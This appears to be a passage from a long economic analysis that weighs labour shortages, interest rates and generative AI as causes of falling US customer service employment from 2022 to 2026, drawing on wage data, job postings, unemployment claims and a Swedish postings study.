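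*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change occupation. Only about one in seven of them could move into growing work with little or no retraining. The main barrier is qualifications, since roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Much of the growth is in health care, construction and management, while the declining jobs are mostly low-paid ones in offices, shops and transport. These projections are based on the skills that jobs require, so they don't show what former customer service representatives have done. They do suggest that nursing vacancies are of little use to a call-centre worker with only a high school diploma.

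Customer service jobs have also helped people without degrees move from low-paid to better-paid work. In testimony to the US Senate, Heck called them "Gateway" jobs for this reason and warned that AI could reduce their number. Route Fifty's *Report warns of AI’s impact on non-college grads’ careers* (2026) describes a study from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that counted around 11 million people in AI-exposed jobs of this kind. Someone who takes a restaurant job because a call centre isn't hiring counts as employed, and may start on similar pay, but has lost that route to better-paid work. This loss can go unnoticed for years when the economy is at full employment.

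### Why scarce labour can make automation pay

The causal claim rests on a simple comparison of costs. In the model that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, use, a firm automates a task when

W / A > P

where W is the wage, A is how much of the task a worker does per hour relative to a machine, and P is the cost of using the machine for an hour. The left side is the cost of getting a machine-hour's worth of work done by a person. A shortage raises W, so tasks that were just too cheap to automate become worth automating.

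Suppose an agent costs $25 an hour and resolves five contacts in that time, at $5 each. A bot that costs $5.20 per resolved contact is more expensive. If a shortage raises the cost of the agent by 10 percent, each contact costs $5.50 and the bot becomes cheaper. However, the wage rise changes the decision only for software that costs between $5.00 and $5.50 per contact. The AI sales agent that Tannenbaum tested cost 1.8 percent as much per conversation as a human, and software that cheap would cost less than human labour at any realistic wage. If firms did not buy it earlier, it was probably unavailable or did not work well enough.

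A shortage has more influence when the main expense is setting up the software. If each agent costs $52,000 a year, an assistant that lets a centre manage with 107 agents instead of 122 saves $780,000 a year, or $858,000 after a 10 percent rise in labour costs. A company that has to pay $800,000 a year for the system and for connecting it to its records would buy it only after the rise. A company that cannot hire enough agents at any wage it is willing to pay may accept a mediocre bot because calls would otherwise go unanswered.

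Economic historians have long argued that scarce or expensive labour encourages firms to mechanize. H. J. Habakkuk claimed in 1962 that American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because American labour was scarcer. Robert Allen has argued that the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain and slowly in France and India because British wages were higher. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, reviews these claims and points out that scarcity also discourages adoption, because it leaves fewer workers to use a new technology and reduces the profits of the firms that would buy it. In most standard models of economic growth, scarce labour slows the adoption of technology.

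According to Acemoglu, a shortage of workers encourages firms to adopt a technology if it lowers the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker, and discourages them if it raises it. In models where machines take over tasks from people, the technology tends to lower the marginal product of labour, so a shortage encourages firms to adopt it.

Bots and assistants, the two main kinds of support software, can differ on this test. Suppose the example centre needs 122 agents but can recruit only 100, so some customers get no answer. A bot that does the work of 10 agents leaves fewer unanswered customers for an extra agent to help. An assistant that makes every agent 15 percent faster lets an extra agent help more of them. The assistant is worth 15 agents to this centre, but 12 if the shortage worsens and the centre can recruit only 80. The bot is worth 10 agents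 in both cases. If the cost of an agent also rises by 10 percent, then at the old cost the bot's value rises from 10 to 11 agents and the assistant's falls from 15 to about 13.

The distinction disappears in a centre that can fill its vacancies, because there the assistant also lowers the marginal product of labour. Once 107 agents can answer everyone, the 108th has nothing to do. So a severe shortage should push firms towards software that works alone, while a mild one that only raises wages could favour either kind of software.

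### Evidence from farms and factories

Acemoglu and Restrepo used ageing populations to test whether a shortage of workers leads firms to automate. Factories depend on workers under about 55 for manual tasks, so ageing makes those workers scarce. They compared the growth in countries' industrial robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014 with the change in the ratio of workers over 55 to younger ones. Where the ratio rose by an extra 10 percentage points, firms installed 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3. Ageing alone accounts for about 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers and Germany had 17.1. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the United States would have closed half of this gap if it had had Germany's demographic trends.

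The causation could run the other way, for example if automated factories attracted fewer young immigrants. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates, which later robots could not have affected, and got very similar results. Robots also spread further in industries that relied more on younger workers and had more tasks suited to automation, as the theory predicts.

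Sudden losses of workers give a cleaner test. In 1964 the US government ended the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms for seasonal work. Farms lost these workers because of a political decision, regardless of which machines were available. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite a 2018 study by Clemens and colleagues, who found that farms responded by adopting mechanical harvesters and switching to crops that were easier to mechanize. They also cite Lewis, who found that metalworking plants adopted more automation in US cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s.

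This evidence makes it likely that a shortage of workers causes automation in some settings, but it is harder to apply to call centres in 2022. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied manufacturing, and they found that ageing had no effect on the adoption of computers, which they class as tools that help workers generally. Under their classification, a language model that answers customers by itself resembles a robot, but one that assists human agents resembles a computer.

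Ageing is also slow and predictable. Robot adoption followed countries' current and future ageing, not their past ageing, which suggests that firms invested with a lasting shortage in mind. The shortage of 2022 had largely eased two years later, but an employer could still have expected workers to become scarcer in the long run. The Burning Glass Institute's *Shifting Demographic and Education Trends and Their Impact on the U.S. Workforce* projects that the US population without college degrees will be significantly smaller by 2034. But it projects that the resulting shortages will be in hospitals, factories and construction, where firms cannot easily automate the work, and that AI will slow the growth of white-collar jobs.

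### How well customer service fits

If a shortage drove the cuts, representatives should have become unusually expensive, and the BLS wage figures show that they did.

| May | Median hourly wage, customer service representatives | Median hourly wage, all occupations | Representatives' wage as a share of the overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $18.16 | $22.26 | 82% |
| 2024 | $20.59 | $23.80 | 87% |
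| 2025 | $21.53 | $24.51 | 88% |

Representatives' median pay rose 19 percent in three years, while the overall median rose 10 percent, roughly in line with prices. Employers cutting the worst-paid jobs may explain part of the difference, but probably not much. Even if the lost jobs had all been the lowest-paid tenth, the new median would be the old 55th percentile, which in most occupations is only a few percent above the old median. The rest of the increase must have come from raises or from a change in the work.

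The comparison with help-desk workers also fits the shortage explanation. Their median pay rose only 7 percent, less than prices, so they became cheaper in real terms. Employers added help-desk jobs while cutting jobs in the occupation that was becoming expensive.

Economists expect employment to fall and pay to rise when workers become scarce. When employers need fewer people, pay should stagnate or fall. Across AI-exposed occupations, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment changed much more than pay did, which suggests weaker demand for workers. In customer service, however, employment fell while pay rose, which is the best evidence that a shortage played some part. But automation could also have raised representatives' pay. If bots take the easy requests, companies may want better-paid people to handle the harder ones that remain. The wage figures don't show whether representatives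 got raises or companies replaced two $17-an-hour agents with one earning $22.

Job openings suggest that by 2026 employers were no longer short of workers in occupations where AI can substitute for them. Companies that can't find staff advertise their vacancies, and they stop when they no longer want to replace people who leave. The Daily Herald quotes a May 2026 report in which Goldman Sachs economists found that openings in these occupations had fallen below pre-pandemic levels, and had fallen more gradually elsewhere. The occupations include more than customer service. The finding does not rule out the 2022 shortage as the original trigger for automation, because a firm that automated in response to it would also have stopped advertising by 2026.

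The main difficulty with the shortage explanation is that the shortage was at its worst before language-model products for support departments existed, and had faded by the time companies could install them. Supporters can answer that big software projects take a year or two, and that a firm that has already paid for a system to replace 15 agents doesn't rehire them when wages stop rising. This could explain why the jobs did not come back.

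It is less clear that the shortage explains continued job losses. The employer survey shows jobs still falling by nearly 5 percent in the year to May 2025, after the labour market had cooled, while the household survey shows almost no loss after 2024. In the household survey, the cuts came one to two years after the shortage peaked, and the time needed to install software could plausibly explain that delay. If the employer survey is right and firms were still cutting at the same pace in 2025, the shortage of 2022 is a poor explanation for the later cuts.

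A shortage also can't explain by itself why firms cut these jobs and not others. Hotels and restaurants had a much worse shortage than insurers, so if scarcity were enough, they would have automated first. They kept hiring because software can't clean a room. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, which predicts that scarcity will lead to automation mainly where machines can already do the tasks. The software is therefore as necessary to the explanation as the shortage, which mainly helps to explain why some firms bought the software sooner than they otherwise would have.

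The method Autor and colleagues used for wages suggests a more direct test. If the shortage drove the cuts, customer service jobs should have fallen most in the states where workers were scarcest in 2022. The test would work better for store service desks than for call centres, because a bank can move its calls from a state with a tight labour market to one with a slack market. The first state would then lose jobs that software had not replaced.

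## The case that economic conditions drive the cuts

Some economists think that economic conditions, rather than AI or a shortage of workers, caused most of the job losses blamed on AI. In their account, companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, borrowing started to become more expensive in March 2022, and head offices tightened budgets. Companies then stopped hiring first for the jobs where managers could save money fastest.

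### From hiring boom to hiring freeze

In the household survey, the number of full-time customer service representatives rose by 294,000, or 16 percent, between 2021 and 2023, then fell by 229,000 by 2025. The fall reversed more than three-quarters of the increase and left slightly more of these workers than in 2021. This pattern is consistent with employers correcting earlier over-hiring. However, starting in 2021 favours this explanation, because the pandemic was still holding employment down that year. The employer survey can't be used to test it, because that survey pools three years of answers, which hides such a short boom.

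Over-hiring explains less of the overall decline in office work. According to Axios, finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, but lost an average of 191,000 a year over the most recent three years. Companies that had simply over-hired would probably cut jobs for a year or so and then start hiring again. These sectors have been shrinking for more than three years, and Axios concludes that something else must be involved.

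Higher interest rates are the most obvious possible economic cause of the cuts. The Federal Reserve raised its target interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to between 5.25 and 5.50 percent in July 2023. Higher rates affect call centres slowly and indirectly. Banks charge more for loans, companies postpone investments, customers buy less, and managers who expect lower profits look for savings.

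*The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market* (Zens, Böck and Zörner, 2020) uses data from 1978 to 2019 to estimate how unemployment in 32 groups of occupations responded to unexpected rate rises. Unemployment took three years or more to adjust fully, and the differences between occupations were largest after one to two years. For the first rises of 2022, that means between the spring of 2023 and the spring of 2024. The household survey shows the number of representatives dropping between 2023 and 2024, which roughly fits that timing.

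Unexpected interest-rate changes accounted for only about a tenth of the unpredictable movement in occupational unemployment. The estimate also leaves out the Federal Reserve's normal response to inflation, which drove most of the rate rises in 2022 and 2023, so it is only a rough guide to that period.

Singh, Suda and Zervou (2022), in *Heterogeneous labor market response to monetary policy*, found that a rise in interest rates slows hiring more at large US firms than at small ones. This is relevant to customer service because big stores and large insurers employ many representatives.

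High turnover makes customer service an easy place to save money. Contact centres lose about 60 percent of their agents a year, or 5 percent a month. If the example centre with 122 agents stops hiring, it will have about 110 two months later, a 10 percent cut with no dismissals. A company that wanted to cut its lawyers or engineers by 10 percent would usually have to wait much longer or pay people to leave.

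### The argument of Iscenko and Curto Millet

Iscenko and Curto Millet make the fullest case that economic conditions explain job losses blamed on AI in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026). Both are economists at Google, which sells AI software and so has an interest in the answer. They wrote the essay for the Economic Innovation Group in response to the payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found the 16 percent relative decline among young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

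Iscenko and Curto Millet's first objection is about timing. The payroll study highlights software developers and customer service representatives, and almost half of the decline among young workers in these two jobs had happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused this, companies would have had to judge a new consumer chatbot good enough to replace junior staff, connect it to their systems, and cut hiring nationwide within about six months. Yet in late 2023, fewer than 6 percent of US businesses with at least 250 employees said they were using AI to produce goods or services, and fewer than 10 percent planned to do so in the next six months.

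They then looked at job advertisements, which should react to changes in hiring plans before headcounts do. Their data, from the labour market company Lightcast, cover more than 238 million US postings between September 2019 and August 2025. Postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later. Iscenko and Curto Millet therefore see the later fall in employment as the delayed result of a hiring freeze, which shrinks a workforce only as people leave.

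A hiring freeze can also make it look as if employers were singling out young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where nobody is hired or laid off for a year. By the end of the year, the 25-year-olds have turned 26 and left the youngest group, and no new 22-year-olds have joined it. Employment at ages 22 to 25 has fallen by 25 percent, because only three of the four ages still have workers. Each older group loses its oldest workers but gains the same number from the group below, so its size doesn't change.

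The example works, but it can't explain a large fall in an occupation's total employment. There are 44 ages between 22 and 65, so if only the oldest workers retire, the freeze that cuts the number of young workers by a quarter cuts the total by about 2 percent. The example also doesn't show why companies stopped hiring. A company that stopped recruiting because it expected a chatbot to take over its junior work would produce the same age pattern as one that stopped because its loans had become expensive.

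If AI were replacing beginners, advertisements for junior jobs should have fallen more than those for senior jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, the two fell roughly in parallel after the spring of 2022, and junior postings stabilized sooner. This is some evidence against the idea that AI mainly replaces beginners, but weaker evidence against the idea that it reduces the need for customer service workers of all kinds.

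Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the freeze's greater effect on AI-exposed occupations to the industries involved. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors the most sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. If so, AI exposure partly measures how badly high interest rates hurt a worker's employer, and a study that ignores this will wrongly attribute some of the damage to AI.

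They also checked early 2020, when generative AI could not have affected hiring, and found that postings for exposed occupations fell more than other postings then, too. But the Federal Reserve was cutting rates in March 2020, so the episode shows at most that these occupations react strongly to sudden shocks, not that they react strongly to high rates. The pattern in postings also differs from the pattern in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposure scores did not meaningfully predict what happened to young workers' employment during the pandemic.

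### Are exposed jobs more sensitive to interest rates?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have tested the interest-rate explanation in two ways. The first compares workers inside the same company, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole company equally. Suppose an insurer employs 100 young call agents, whose jobs are highly exposed to AI, and 100 young building inspectors, whose jobs are much less exposed. If high rates lead the insurer to cut both groups to 90, there is no gap between them. If it instead keeps 80 agents and 95 inspectors, the number of agents has fallen 16 percent relative to the number of inspectors (80 ÷ 95 = 0.84), which financial pressure that affected both groups equally can't explain.

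The gap among young workers remained in this comparison, and also after excluding information companies and computer systems design firms, two of the industries where a post-pandemic correction was most likely. These results rebut the claim that exposed workers simply work in the wrong industries, but they don't rule out that managers under pressure start with the jobs that are easiest to cut. An insurer that keeps its inspectors but stops replacing call agents, because so many of them quit, would produce this kind of gap without using AI.

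The other test measures how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares estimates of this sensitivity from Zens and colleagues with AI exposure scores. On average, jobs more exposed to AI were less sensitive to interest rates. Construction work, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. The paper also splits occupations into a more and a less rate-sensitive half. In both, young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average.

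Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study by Zens and colleagues for the opposite conclusion. Each side relies on a different part of it. After estimating how much unemployment rose in each of the 32 groups, Zens and colleagues asked which kinds of work went with a bigger rise:

| Feature of the occupation | Link with a bigger rise in unemployment after a rate rise |
|---|---|
| Work that can move offshore | Strong |
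| Manual tasks | Strong |
| Jobs in industries that follow the business cycle | Strong |
| Routine tasks | Positive but weak |
| Abstract tasks, such as solving complex problems | None |

Iscenko and Curto Millet rely on the finding for routine tasks, which Zens and colleagues describe as easily automated. By routine they mean repetitive work that follows fixed rules, which older computers and robots could take over. Language models can also help with writing, analysis and programming, much of which counts as abstract work. A job can therefore have a high AI exposure score without being routine, and abstract jobs were no more sensitive to rates than others.

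Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the estimates for whole occupations, which combine the effects of all these features. Many manual jobs, such as building houses and driving trucks, are highly sensitive to interest rates but barely exposed to AI. These jobs pull the overall relationship between AI exposure and rate sensitivity in the opposite direction from the one that would support Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument. For the average exposed job, the reply from Brynjolfsson and colleagues is stronger because it compares exposure and rate sensitivity directly.

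This evidence is much less conclusive for customer service. Call-centre work has two features associated with sensitivity to interest rates: it is fairly routine, as with returns and address changes, and it is easy to offshore by the study's measure, because it needs neither face-to-face contact nor a particular location. But the study doesn't show how sensitive the work actually is, because Zens and colleagues put customer service in one large "administrative support" group with secretaries and many kinds of clerk. The study also measures unemployment, so it doesn't count a representative who quits and finds work in a hospital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the rate data are coarser than the exposure scores, and that young workers may react differently from the workforce as a whole.

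In their reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other forces probably caused at least some of the decline before 2024, because the gap within companies between young workers who are more and less exposed to AI becomes statistically significant only in that year.

An update six months later made the interest-rate explanation harder to sustain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. That leaves the exposed group 19 percent behind (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from 15 percent in July 2025, so the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

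Over-hiring does not explain this gap well either, because by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers. The later decline took them below it.

The update also weakens the case for AI in some respects. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of it opened before generative AI was widely used. With improved data, the comparisons within companies depend more on how the researchers set them up. They call the results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

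### Checking the argument on customer service

The 38 percent figure covers a wide range of occupations, including programmers and financial analysts, and customer service differs from most of them. Insurers, which employ 12 percent of customer service representatives, are in one of the three sectors that Iscenko and Curto Millet call most sensitive to interest rates. Retailers, which employ 15 percent, and contract call centres are not. Banks and telephone companies also employ representatives, but a squeeze confined to the three sectors would not directly reach the many who work elsewhere.

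Insurers are a doubtful example of the squeeze because they invest much of their customers' money in bonds, and higher interest rates can raise their income. Between May 2022 and May 2023, as rates rose steeply, the number of representatives at insurers barely changed.

The early losses came in contract call centres and general merchandise stores, where about 47,000 jobs disappeared that year. Economic conditions could explain both. A bank that needs to save money can reduce its contract with a call centre more easily than it can dismiss its own staff. Shoppers bought unusually large amounts of goods during the pandemic and later shifted back to travel and restaurants, which left stores with fewer orders and returns to handle. Neither explanation depends on chatbots or on these employers being unusually sensitive to interest rates.

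Economic conditions explain help-desk jobs less well. About a fifth of help-desk workers work for computer systems design firms, which belong to professional and technical services, one of the three supposedly vulnerable sectors. They also have a high AI exposure score. If rate-sensitive industries were the main reason for the losses, help-desk workers should have fared at least as badly as representatives, but employers added help-desk jobs.

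Turnover could explain part of the difference. Customer service representatives leave their occupation about twice as often as help-desk workers, so a hiring freeze of equal length would shrink customer service about twice as fast. But help desks didn't shrink. Employers must have replaced the help-desk workers who left and added more, so any budget pressure they felt did not reach every support job.

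Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar puzzle in payroll records, where employment of the youngest customer service workers fell considerably after 2022 while employment of older ones kept growing. The ageing effect that Iscenko and Curto Millet describe can't explain this in contact centres. Their example assumes that nobody quits, but contact centre agents leave so often that a hiring freeze would quickly shrink every age group. Employers in the payroll sample must therefore have kept hiring older representatives.

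The sample is not representative, however. It covers full-time workers at companies that used the same payroll provider from 2021 onward, and such companies tend to grow faster than others. A company with a frozen budget might also hire an experienced agent who needs no training in place of two beginners. The pattern rules out a complete hiring freeze, but not tighter budgets.

### Downturns decide when, technology decides which jobs

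Economic conditions and technology can both contribute to job cuts. Companies often put off reorganizing their work while business is good, because retraining staff and changing procedures costs them sales. They lose less by reorganizing when business is slow. A new technology may therefore have little effect on jobs for years and then eliminate many within a few months.

*Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) found that US jobs made up of routine tasks, such as clerical and factory work, have been disappearing for decades, but that essentially all of the losses occurred in economic downturns. After the recessions that began in 1990, 2001 and 2007, output recovered but these jobs did not. The recessions determined when the jobs were cut, and technology was part of the reason they did not come back.

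In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2018) used job advertisements to compare US metropolitan areas that the 2007 to 2009 recession hit hard with areas it hit less hard. Employers in the hard-hit areas raised their education and skill requirements by more, and had not lowered them by the end of 2015. Companies that raised their requirements also invested more in equipment. Requirements rose most in routine office and sales work, where wages also rose relative to other jobs.

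Customer service after 2022 resembles this description in some ways. The jobs did not return after the drop, and representatives' median pay rose while their numbers fell. Both would happen if employers used a slowdown to reorganize and then kept fewer but more skilled agents. Axios describes a similar sequence in office work, with cuts first and streamlining afterwards.

The example centre shows how the two causes combine. Suppose it had put off installing the bot, which would reduce its staff from 122 to 113, because the change would disrupt service. Head office then freezes hiring for two months, which leaves 110 agents. Callers wait longer, and the manager installs the bot to cope. When the freeze ends, the centre hires 3 people instead of 12. Without the freeze, it would have kept 122 agents for longer, and without the bot, it would have gone back to 122. The 9 lost jobs can't be divided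 into a percentage caused by AI and a percentage caused by the freeze, because the centre needed both to lose any of them when it did.

Other research only partly supports this picture. Zens and colleagues found that routine workers lose somewhat more than others when interest rates rise, but the link is weak. They suggest this is because expensive credit gives companies a motive to replace workers with machines but also makes the machines more expensive to finance. Financing matters less for a chatbot that a company pays for by the conversation than for a factory robot. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, examined recoveries from 71 recessions in 17 developed countries outside the United States. They found that industries with more routine work did not regain jobs more slowly after the recent recessions, though they should have if companies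 everywhere used downturns to replace workers with technology.

The United States also had no recession after 2022, which is a further difficulty for the theory. Bovino (2026) explains in *Balancing act*, a U.S. Bank commentary, that the usual warning signs appeared in 2022 and 2023, but higher interest rates only partly affected the economy. Many households and businesses had borrowed at low fixed rates, and savings and steady incomes kept people spending. So the theory can apply only if a slowdown in hiring, without a fall in output, is enough to make companies reorganize, which the earlier research did not test.

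### Growth and job cuts in 2026

Weak demand is a poor explanation for cuts in 2026. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate. When customers buy more, a company usually gets more questions about orders and bills.

Employment looked much weaker than output. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. The whole decline was in government jobs, while private employers added 6,000. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) puts the average gain over the year to November at 71,000 jobs a month.

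Such small gains need not mean that employers want few workers. The labour force shrank by about a million people in a year, and the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that, with almost no net immigration, an average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, thinks the economy is at or near full employment. But hourly wages rose only 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, and a severe shortage of workers would normally push pay up faster. *Hiring suffers a blow* (2026), by the consulting firm KPMG, describes the demand for workers and the supply as falling together, which fits both the shrinking labour force and the slow wage growth.

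Interest rates are not a convincing reason for new job cuts either, because the Federal Reserve's rate is about 1.5 points below its 2023 peak. The Fed raised the rate by a quarter of a point in September to fight inflation caused by energy prices, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* (2026). It then held the rate at about 3.9 percent in October, according to Scripps News' *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation* (2026).

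Supporters of the interest-rate explanation can argue that high rates take years to have their full effect on the economy. Zens and colleagues estimate that a peak in July 2023 could still have been affecting unemployment in the summer of 2026. But they also estimate that the differences between occupations peak after one to two years and then fade. If high rates had caused the gap between exposed and less exposed workers, it should have been narrowing by 2026, but among young workers it was still growing.

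A better argument is that growth in 2026 was uneven. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a surge of investment in data centres alongside falling investment in housing. Building a data centre adds to output but creates hardly any customer service calls. Prices were also rising faster than wages, so the average worker could buy less. A retailer could therefore face weak sales and cut its service staff as a result, even in an economy growing at more than 4 percent.

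This argument is weaker for the office industries. Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services produce more than 40 percent of US output with about 20 percent of the country's workers, and Axios reports that their output kept growing over the three years they were cutting jobs. If customers had stopped buying, output would have fallen. Banks and insurers may still have been trying to reduce costs, perhaps prompted by high interest rates, but they were doing more business with fewer people.

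## Whether the decline began before the AI tools were in use

If generative AI caused the decline, the decline should have started only after companies could use the tools, which for customer service means the second half of 2023 at the earliest. It should also have grown as more companies adopted them. If high interest rates caused it, the decline should have started in 2022 and eased after the Federal Reserve began cutting its rate in September 2024. The Federal Reserve began raising its rate in March 2022, only eight months before ChatGPT was released. Official headcounts are too coarse to distinguish the two dates, so researchers use job postings, unemployment claims and payroll records, usually for all AI-exposed occupations together.

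If the decline began in early 2022, ChatGPT can't have started it, since few employers could have planned for a product that hadn't been released. That wouldn't show what kept the decline going, though. If it began in 2023, either ChatGPT or interest rate rises could have started it, because the effects of rate rises differ most between occupations one to two years later.

### Why postings turn before headcounts

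Postings, hires and headcounts start to fall at different times even when they reflect the same decision. If a call centre with 100 staff loses 11 a year and its manager decides to replace only 6 of them, postings fall first, then hires, while headcount shrinks gradually, by 5 a year.

| | Jobs advertised in the year | Representatives at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 11 | 100 |
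| Year 1 | 6 | 95 |
| Year 2 | 6 | 91 |
| Year 3 | 6 | 87 |

Postings drop 45 percent at once and then stay level. Hires fall some weeks later, when the manager would have filled the missing vacancies. Headcount falls by only 4 or 5 percent a year, but it keeps falling until the centre has about 55 representatives and just 6 leave each year. Job losses in 2025 can therefore result from a decision made in 2022, and the gap in employment can keep widening after the gap in postings has stopped growing.

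Unemployment claims count people who have lost a job, so a manager who stops replacing staff who leave adds no one to the claims. Claims can still rise when hiring slows, because people who were laid off take longer to find work.

### Unemployment claims

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tracks unemployment risk in 22 broad occupational groups from January 2015 to October 2025. Unemployment risk here is a rough probability of being on unemployment benefits, calculated by dividing the number of claimants in each group by the number of people employed in it. The claimant data come from monthly US state reports to the Department of Labor, which give each claimant's last occupation. Frank's affiliations include an institute at Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

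Workers in jobs exposed to AI normally have a much lower risk than construction workers and others whose jobs have little exposure. Their advantage grew in 2020 and 2021, when many office workers could work from home. It began to shrink sharply in early 2022, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it disappeared. The risk in the most exposed occupations reached a low in early 2022, rose for months before ChatGPT came out, and then levelled off. Office and administrative support, the group that includes customer service representatives, followed the same pattern.

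Frank and colleagues also tested interest rates directly. When they left rates out, exposed jobs seemed to suffer a large and highly significant setback after the release of ChatGPT. When they let exposed jobs respond differently to the federal funds rate, the setback attributed to ChatGPT was no longer significant, and including it explained almost nothing more. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that treat November 2022 as the start of an experiment, but it is weaker evidence that rates were the cause. The federal funds rate rose steeply in 2022 and stayed high while AI spread, so in a regression it can pick up the effect of almost anything else that changed in those years.

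Earlier AI tools might also explain why the decline began early. Frank and colleagues reply that the only likely candidate, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, came out in June 2022 and could not have affected office clerks or lawyers. Customer service is a partial exception, because many support centres already had scripted bots, and the software company with the 15 percent productivity gain introduced its assistant in the winter of 2020 to 2021. But such assistants were rare before 2023, and scripted bots were not new in 2022.

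The claims data are limited as evidence about AI. Risk rose from an unusually low level and by 2025 was back to about its pre-pandemic level, so much of the rise looks like the end of a boom. Claims also leave out people whom employers never hired, and most of the evidence for an AI effect concerns those people. Risk that stayed level after ChatGPT's release is evidence against a wave of AI layoffs, but AI could still have slowed hiring.

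Frank and colleagues examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study new entrants. Months before ChatGPT was released, the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting a smaller share than usual of the jobs most exposed to AI. They had no such shortfall in the least exposed jobs but did in better-paid jobs, so their difficulties were not limited to AI-exposed work. Most people who enter customer service need only a high school diploma, so this finding is only indirect evidence about customer service jobs.

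### Job postings in the United States

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes the pattern an AI effect should produce, then tests for it. If AI had an effect, postings for occupations more and less exposed to it would have moved together before ChatGPT, and a lasting gap would have opened at some point afterwards. A growing gap would be the most convincing sign.

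The economists used Lightcast job postings from 2018 to 2025 and an Anthropic score of exposure to AI that takes account of actual use. They classed occupations scoring at least 0.2 on its scale of 0 to 1 as highly exposed, a group that almost certainly includes customer service. For each quarter, they calculated the change in postings for these occupations compared with the summer of 2022, relative to the change for other occupations.

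Neither sign of an AI effect appeared. The gap began to open before 2022, showed no clear change in its path after ChatGPT was released, and stopped growing after 2023. Postings for junior and senior jobs in the exposed occupations also moved in parallel, as Iscenko and Curto Millet had found with data from the same company. The economists conclude that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main cause.

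Higher interest rates do not explain the early start either. The Federal Reserve did not raise its rate until March 2022, so a gap that opened before 2022 must have begun for some other reason, though higher rates could have widened it.

The levelling-off in job postings after 2023 is weaker evidence against the AI explanation than it seems. As the call-centre example shows, a constant shortfall in postings keeps reducing employment for years. Postings are also becoming a less reliable guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that generative AI may lead employers to advertise more jobs they have little intention of filling. If that happens more in occupations exposed to AI, it would hide part of a fall in real hiring. Still, if AI were replacing more of the work each year, postings for these jobs should have kept falling after 2023, and up to 2025 they did not.

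### Postings and employment in Sweden

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used those months to separate the two causes. They collected 4.6 million job ads that employers placed on Platsbanken, the country's largest recruitment site, between January 2020 and February 2026, and compared the most exposed quarter of occupations with the rest:

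log of postings = occupation effect + month effect + β₁ × (exposed, from April 2022) + β₂ × (exposed, from December 2022)

The occupation effect accounts for some jobs always having more ads than others, and the month effect removes changes that affect every job equally. β₁ measures how much further ads for exposed jobs fell once rates started rising, and β₂ measures any additional fall after ChatGPT's release.

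The estimates were −0.127 for β₁ and −0.062 for β₂. For every 100 ads a month that an exposed occupation would have had if it had kept pace with others, it had about 88 after the rate rise and about 83 after ChatGPT's release. The drop to 88 is statistically significant, but the further drop to 83 could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

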